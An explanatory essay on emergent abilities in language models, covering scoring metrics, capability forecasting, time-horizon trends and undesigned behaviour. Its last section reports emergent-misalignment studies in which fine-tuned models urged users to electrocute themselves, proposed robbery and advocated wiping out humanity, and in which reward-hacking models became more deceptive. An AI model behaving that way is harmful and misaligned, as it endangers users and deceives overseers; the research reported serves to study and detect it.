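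Token edit distance illustrates his point. If the correct answer is 400 and each digit is a token, 900 has one wrong token and 399 has three. CSET likewise notes that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

This view is compatible with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who treat the task and the metric as separate choices and accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. They consider a smooth score better for following progress, even if an all-or-nothing score is better for judging usefulness. For example, an exploit that nearly works does no damage, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of present danger. But a developer who looks only at that score will not see that successive models are getting closer to a working exploit.

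Partial credit is also hard to design for complex tasks. CSET's example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans. It is far from obvious how to give such plans partial credit that would indicate when a future model will make a real difference.

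Another remedy, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is to keep the all-or-nothing score and enlarge the test. That works well for arithmetic, because a program can write and mark 3,000 sums in moments, but paying experts to score 3,000 attack plans would cost too much. Both remedies therefore work least well for some of the abilities that worry governments most.

### Whether the smooth scores came too late

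CSET also objects that the alternative scores came only after researchers had found the jumps. An analyst who knows where a jump is can keep trying metrics until one removes it. Schaeffer and colleagues worry about the reverse, that researchers can find jumps by looking at enough combinations.

The objection is only partly fair. The team chose these measures after the jumps had been observed, but did not invent them to remove the jumps. The Brier score dates from 1950, and BIG-bench already included it. Token edit distance adapts a standard way of comparing strings.

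Wei's version of the objection is stronger. He agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The 2022 loss measurements had not made the jumps predictable. He suggested a test in which researchers use small models to forecast a large model's loss, then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

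Schaeffer and colleagues did part of this by showing that a model's accuracy on long answers follows approximately from its accuracy on one-digit answers. This connects two scores for an existing model, but a developer cannot use it to predict how a larger model that has not been trained yet will score. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly criticized the paper for not explaining how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and concluded that the abilities are "still unpredictable".

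### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Some jumps remain after rescoring. Wei gives the example of a BIG-bench task in which models convert International Phonetic Alphabet text into ordinary spelling. Loss is a continuous measure, but on this task it still departs sharply from its earlier trend. He also shows results in which several BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains jumps even when the model has to make only one prediction.

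Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might emerge abruptly while others only appear to because of the metric. They also discuss a rival account in which performance follows one power law up to a certain scale and a different one beyond it.

Wei also answers two criticisms of the plots themselves. One is that a logarithmic axis for model size makes gradual growth look sudden. He redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. The other is that the curve would be smooth if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepts that this may be true but still finds it notable that performance is flat below some size and rises above it, so the rise could not be predicted from the flat part. With this concession, he gives up the claim that the change is abrupt and defends emergence as a change that nobody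 could have predicted.

His hardest cases for the scoring explanation are tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, p^L can fall only if p falls, so harsh scoring cannot turn steady improvement into a dip. Something else must have changed, such as the models' accuracy on individual tokens or the way their errors cluster.

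### Better tests for a real jump

Recent research focuses less on whether emergence exists than on how to check a particular case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, continuous measures can show how robust a jump is, but researchers do not yet know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

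One improvement is to compare a continuous score with what guessing would achieve, as Du and colleagues did with their Brier-score baseline of 0.75 for four-option questions. A model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A series of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes this as moving the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a baseline for the task. LaMDA's smooth curves are good evidence of gradual learning only where the scores are better than the guessing baseline.

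Small details of a score can also determine whether a jump appears. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of the Brier score. One rescales the model's probabilities for the listed options to add up to one, and the other uses the raw probabilities. With raw probabilities, performance on MMLU still stayed flat and then improved sharply, while arithmetic and Persian question-answering showed no sharp rise. But the raw version tracked accuracy less closely on those two tasks, especially the Persian one, so a smoother curve may reflect something less relevant to the ability being tested.

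A continuous metric does not rule out an effect of scoring. The quantity p^L is a continuous function of p, but it still produces steep curves. Plotting p itself can also mislead, because if the probability of the right token rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a plot with a linear scale shows a flat line near zero, although the loss has halved.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped during training, at a point that varied with the random seed. When they copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement, which is their best evidence that something real had changed.

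Switching to a continuous score can make a jump disappear, but it can also reveal a split between training runs that an all-or-nothing score hides. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model with few MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs had an accuracy near zero, but their losses fell into separate groups.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a procedure that would also address the complaint about hindsight. Researchers would test models of a range of sizes on a benchmark, using both a continuous score and an all-or-nothing score. They would fit a curve to the continuous score using only models below the apparent threshold, use it to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score should rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the result. If the continuous score itself breaks from its trend, that is evidence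 of a real jump. A correct prediction would support the scoring explanation much more convincingly than a smooth curve drawn after the results are known.

Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, suggests further checks. A jump should persist when researchers change the prompt and when they analyze easy and hard questions separately, and ideally they should identify a mechanism behind it. Few of the jumps in the 2022 survey have undergone tests this demanding.

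### How a House committee used the result

The publicity for the 2023 paper went well beyond its evidence. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The article also said there was no need to worry about stumbling on such a system. The paper had rescored arithmetic and benchmark questions for models up to the size of GPT-3, and did not forecast any future model's abilities.

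On 14 December 2023, six members of the US House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which planned to fund outside research. They complained that findings in AI safety are often "self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism (Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They asked NIST to hold the research it funds to rigorous scientific standards.

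In the letter, they described a finding of "emergent capabilities" as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". In the footnotes, they cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, for the finding, and the 22 May 2023 version of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper for the analysis. CSET instead took the letter to be referring to the survey by Wei and colleagues, which is an understandable reading because Schaeffer and colleagues were answering that survey.

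Bubeck and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They argued that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Their central claim was about what one model could do, so it did not depend on whether the model's abilities had appeared abruptly as models grew. They did not compare models of different sizes to find out.

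Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or any claim from the Microsoft paper, which they do not cite. They studied emergence as a sudden jump in ability and explained it as an effect of measurement. The abilities that Bubeck and colleagues described are closer to emergence as undesigned behaviour, because a model trained to predict text turned out to be able to do many other things. Gradual improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would not be evidence against that, since it would not change which problems GPT-4 solved in front of the researchers.

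The committee members' concern about the Microsoft paper's rigour was reasonable, but the statistical analysis they cited did not address that paper. A stronger criticism is that outsiders could not use the version of GPT-4 the paper tested or inspect the training data, so they could not rule out that the model had seen similar problems before. Bubeck and colleagues also acknowledged that their approach was informal.

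Schaeffer and colleagues explained some of the jumps in the survey by Wei and colleagues but left others untested, so it would be too strong to call even that survey debunked. Their result also doesn't make dangerous abilities less of a concern, because an ability that grows gradually can still become dangerous. Gradual growth is a reason to test for such an ability using scores that give partial credit, before the all-or-nothing score starts to rise.

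## Emergence as a failure of prediction

After Wei conceded that results from more model sizes might smooth out a jump, his case for emergence rested on unpredictability. Whether an ability is unpredictable depends as much on the forecasters as on the models, and few of the abilities that researchers call emergent have a recorded forecast that could be used to test the claim.

### Suddenness and predictability

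Water heated at sea level stays liquid up to 100 °C and then boils. The change is abrupt, but anyone who has seen water boil before can predict it. Someone who had never seen a liquid boil, and had no theory of boiling, could not predict it from measurements of water between 20 and 90 °C.

CSET treats suddenness and unpredictability as two separate elements of the usual claim about language models, but early papers tended to discuss them together. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues contrasted loss, which falls smoothly with scale, with particular abilities that can appear abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Developers could therefore be confident that a larger model would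 be better overall without knowing what it could do. This was a fair description of the field in 2022, but Ganguli and colleagues examined known results and did not test whether a better method could have forecast them.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a successful forecast of a gradual change. The company had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Gradual changes can also surprise forecasters, as happened in 2024, when the length of the tasks that AI models can complete began to grow faster.

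| | Predicted beforehand | Not predicted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Water boiling at 100 °C at sea level | GPT-3's rise from under 1% to 80% on three-digit addition |
| **Gradual** | GPT-4's loss | The faster growth in the length of tasks that models complete |

Discussions of emergence often overlook gradual changes that nobody forecast. These changes produce no striking plot, and people may notice them only after results have drifted from the old trend for a year or more.

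### How to forecast an ability

To predict a planned model's score on a task, a developer starts with a scaling law, fitted to small models, that relates loss to training compute. A second curve relates the task score to loss. This curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. The developer uses the first curve to predict the model's loss from its compute, and the second to predict its score from that loss.

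For a test with four options per question, the second curve might be

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

where L is loss, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steep the rise is. Suppose that loss is 2 × C^(−0.1), with compute C measured in multiples of the smallest model's, and that k is 12. The table compares two possible values of m.

| Compute | Loss | Score if m = 1.0 | Score if m = 0.9 |
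|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 28% | 26% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 1.00 | 62% | 42% |

After training the first three models, a developer can tell the two curves apart only by the difference between 28% and 26%, which chance could easily produce on a test of 1,000 questions. Yet the forecasts for the fourth model differ by 20 percentage points, even though the loss forecast is perfect and the model has only ten times the compute of the third.

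With better data the method can work well. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used two such curves to forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with loss measured on the correct answers to the test questions rather than on general text. Training the small models used to fit the curves took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of their actual scores. Benchmarks on which scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next were harder to forecast.

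Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its success on short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was good for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, where a surprise would be most likely because small models almost never solve them.

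### Where the steps break

The loss curve holds only while the developer keeps the same training recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some improvements in training help mainly at large scale. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only on small models could badly underestimate how well a large one would perform.

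Training data also change, and they may matter more than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. The paper measured performance by the average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses can't be compared between models trained on different text. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they use a loss curve from last year's dataset to predict the performance of a model trained on a new one. These training runs were tiny by current standards, and the balance between data and design could differ in large ones.

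Predicting a model's score from its loss fails when something other than loss improves the score. After pretraining, the text-prediction stage, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed at a task. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a curve fitted to earlier models' loss could not have predicted it.

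*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) identifies a further problem with multiple-choice tests. To forecast a model's accuracy, one has to forecast the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one, question by question. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08, and the remaining probability goes to text that is not one of the options. The model's answer counts as correct. If a larger model gives the same two options 0.12 and 0.13, its answer counts as wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

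"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how scoring weakens forecasts in five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The logarithm of the probability a model gave the correct option followed compute fairly closely. Converting that logarithm to a probability weakened the relation, rescaling the probability against the other options weakened it further, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened it again. Much of the information that would help a forecaster is therefore lost in calculating accuracy. This problem differs from the compounding of errors over long answers because it arises even when the answer is a single letter.

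Extrapolation also assumes that the curves keep their shape beyond the models already trained, and they may not. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Performance got worse as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it answered almost every question correctly.

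In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data to find out how common such failures are. Performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The 39% figure depends on which tasks earlier researchers chose to study and on what counts as a good fit, so it does not measure how often forecasts succeed in general. It does suggest that the success on Bhagia and colleagues' four benchmarks is far from guaranteed elsewhere.

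### Using further training to see a jump early

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make predictions from the flat part of the curve, where small models prompted with a few examples score no better than guessing. Researchers can fine-tune these models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat guessing at a smaller scale than prompted ones, and at a smaller scale still when they are fine-tuned on more examples.

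"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" describes a way to estimate when a model will succeed at a task without fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve to show how the amount of data shifted the point at which an ability emerged. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. They tested the method on MMLU, mathematical word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. In the best cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

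A fourfold lead in training compute is short. A developer whose compute grew fourfold each year would have about a year's notice, and in less favourable cases the lead was smaller. The method's predictions were tested against larger models that already existed, so the results were already known. The method also requires a good set of examples of the ability. To learn when larger models might do a dangerous task unaided, a developer would have to train small models to do it.

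Forecasting the whole field is harder because forecasters must also guess what companies will build. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt has run forecasting competitions on this with real money. CSET describes the record as mixed, because forecasts made in 2021 greatly underestimated the results of 2022, while the next year's were much more accurate. The most striking miss in Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the forecast was 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. Unlike most claims of emergence, this was strictly a failed forecast, because the predicted number had been recorded a year earlier.

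### The length of task that models can complete

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure that has no 100% ceiling. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A curve then relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. One way to write the curve is

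chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how fast success falls off on longer tasks. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task about 6% of the time. With horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours, the rate is 20%, 50% and 80%. When horizons grow steadily, a forecaster can therefore estimate when a task that models hardly ever complete will become routine.

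In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months. Extending that trend from one hour in March 2025 gives about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between, but it shows that a forecast can be far off even when no single model makes a dramatic jump.

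*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, though the forecast had more than a year left to run.

The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis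 could not rule out a bias that grows with difficulty, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to faster people.

The trend is also a poor guide to work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that an AI will soon complete week-long programming tasks therefore does not imply that it will choose good research questions.

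### The 2026 change in the loss trend

Loss itself was supposed to be predictable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed loss as a common basis for safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code.

METR fitted two straight lines to these figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Over nine months, the old line would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the new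 line gives a fall of about 0.12.

The change may be larger or smaller than seven times. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the held-out text is small and that OpenAI began dividing text into tokens differently with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the switch, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, but the switch came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026.

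One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that a model finished around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. Anthropic's losses offer some support for this explanation. They also seem to have started falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, and METR attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's steadier progress beforehand. The two companies use different test data, so nobody can compare the slopes directly.

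Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though with wide uncertainty. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause: OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when reinforcement learning produced its first reasoning models, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because catching up ends once the backlog is used up, while faster research could continue or accelerate.

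Capability measures changed pace at a different time from loss. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's losses show a break in early 2026, but the combined capability indices kept by Epoch AI and METR do not. The indices show a break in 2024, when OpenAI's losses were barely moving. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, though all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that doing this well improves benchmark scores with little change in loss. Someone who forecast capability from OpenAI's losses would have expected too little progress in 2024 and 2025, and then an acceleration in 2026 that the indices do not show.

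### How a smooth trend changes slope

A scaling law relates loss to compute, while a trend over time relates loss to the date. The trend can change even when the scaling law stays the same. If loss is a·C^(−b) and compute grows exponentially at a rate g, the logarithm of loss falls at the rate b·g. If a company decides to spend more and g doubles, the logarithm of loss falls twice as fast, which no one could have predicted from the earlier points on the trend. A discovery that makes training more efficient has much the same effect as extra compute. Without such changes, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more slowly over time, because under a power law each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

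The industry's best score can start rising faster even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company's models score 100 and gain 10 points a year, while a rival's score 90 and gain 20. The rival catches up after one year, so the best score rises by 10 points in the first year and by 20 in every year after that. A forecaster who had tracked only the best score would see an unexplained acceleration.

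Error bars calculated from the scatter of past points around a line cover random variation, but only if the line continues. To allow for a change of slope, a forecaster has to estimate how often such changes happen, and too few have happened to estimate this well.

### Abilities that nobody measures, and later gains

The most basic limit, which CSET notes, is that nobody can predict an ability they did not think to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is partly trivial, because outsiders had never seen the test data. But even with a perfect forecast of loss, researchers could not list what the model would be able to do, because they can relate loss to performance only on tasks they already have.

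Ganguli and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 about how open-ended language models are. They had a language model predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had built it for, and found racial bias in its predictions. A benchmark for that ability would have been easy to make, but someone had to think of it first. On harder subjects, testing can take a long time even when the question is obvious. CSET points out that researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run the RAND trials on biological attacks.

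What a trained model can do in practice also depends on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most it can do. These techniques keep improving. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one benchmark. A plot of the model's scores by date would show a jump, even though its parameters had not changed.

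*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured such gains by the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. In the worked example above, with m at 1.0, a fivefold increase would raise the forecast score from 62% to 89%.

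Forecasters therefore have to state which prompts, tools and further training they assume. Even then, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. CSET observes that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

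## Emergence as behaviour nobody designed

Behaviour is emergent in this sense if nobody specified it or trained for it, even if it appeared gradually or someone predicted it. A developer can correctly forecast an ability without having designed it. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most groups of programming problems, but nobody at the company wrote the method the model uses to solve them.

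The best-known definition of this kind comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The paper describes recent AI history as a series of steps towards more emergent behaviour. In the 1990s, programs increasingly learned to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer had written. From about 2010, deep networks also learned which features of the raw data to use, a choice experts had previously made by hand. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning.

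In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) objected that Bommasani and colleagues' definition better describes a self-organising system. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity, such as ice melting as it warms. This is close to emergence as a jump, although he noted that the change is not always quick. Under Bommasani and colleagues' definition, a skill that improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest could still be emergent.

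Criticism of all-or-nothing scores therefore doesn't affect this meaning. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its sums, they changed the shape of the curve but not how the model had learned to add. Researchers still have to test whether the behaviour occurs, which is difficult in some of the best-known cases.

### Evidence from inside the model

Everything a network learns meets Bommasani and colleagues' definition of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter one. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, which is a collective property of its atoms that nobody designed. People rarely call a calculator's functions emergent, because engineers built them in. A language model is in some ways closer to the calculator, because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing. Its complicated behaviour may simply reflect complicated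 data.

This is why they require a simpler description of the network's internals that predicts what it does. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly from one organisation to another;
- the system uses compressed internal representations;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
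- abilities learned on one task also solve different tasks.

Berti and colleagues turn this into three checks: whether a small mechanism inside the network tracks the ability, whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from the mechanism alone, ignoring the other parameters. The small network in which Nanda and colleagues found a rotation mechanism for addition does well on all three. Nobody designed the mechanism, but the researchers had trained the network to add.

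Krakauer and colleagues also don't accept that a skill is emergent just because nobody trained the model for it. Calling it emergent for that reason means assuming that the skill is new and general, that the model is not relying on memorised text or shortcuts, that simpler models lack the skill, and that nobody could have expected it from the data. They found that none of these assumptions had been conclusively verified for language models. They also suggest that text may work somewhat like a programming language, in which case the training data could have programmed the skill.

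*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that nobody can deduce a network's general abilities from the activity of each neuron, so explaining the parts in more detail will not make those abilities any less emergent. This is probably too strong, since Nanda and colleagues did explain how a network generalises, though only a tiny one. The argument also has the same problem as the broad definition, because a memorised answer is just as hard to deduce from individual neurons as a general skill.

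### Whether in-context learning explains the other abilities

Sheng Lu and colleagues asked in a 2023 paper whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning. According to Krakauer and colleagues' summary, Lu's team argues that larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt. Instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, adds to the effect. This is plausible for much of the 2022 evidence, because many of those tests put worked examples in the prompt. If so, most of the abilities listed as separate would be one general ability applied to many tasks.

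That would simplify the picture, but it would not show that anyone designed the abilities. In-context learning is Bommasani and colleagues' main example of something nobody specifically trained for. It is also one of the better candidates for Krakauer and colleagues' test, since Olsson and colleagues traced much of it to induction heads in small models. The argument is a stronger objection to emergence as a failed forecast, because a predictable improvement in one ability would make many others less surprising.

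It also cannot easily explain undesigned behaviour that appears without examples in the prompt. The most studied case comes from further training.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues, who had found this behaviour by accident, called it emergent misalignment.

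They also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, as measured by 44 test questions, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing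 a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model o3-mini for wrong answers produced the same result. This is good evidence that nobody designed the behaviour, because a reward is a single number, so the model could not have copied a malicious character from the text of the training answers. However, the effect was weaker in more realistic settings. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on flawed data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent.

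Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", had the greatest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A single internal variable that both tracks and controls the behaviour is much of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

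Emergent misalignment may not depend on the same internal variable in every case. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse. They did not test OpenAI's feature in GPT-4o, so the two results can both be right. Still, the evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger among similar datasets than for emergent misalignment in general.

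Li and colleagues also show that undesigned behaviour can be predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts and its average activity on the planned training data. The smaller this distance, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07. The method predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers from a model trained on harmful data, but not whether a given dataset will cause misalignment.

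The misalignment rate depends heavily on the choice of training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate of up to 60% after training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset, but only 20% after training on a different 5%. Li and colleagues found that writing the same content as code rather than advice cut the rate by about half on average.

How researchers measure the effect matters too. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

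shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relation to size. Across the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions most studies use, but it still shifted discrimination by 0.18. The model with the largest shift lost nearly 7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

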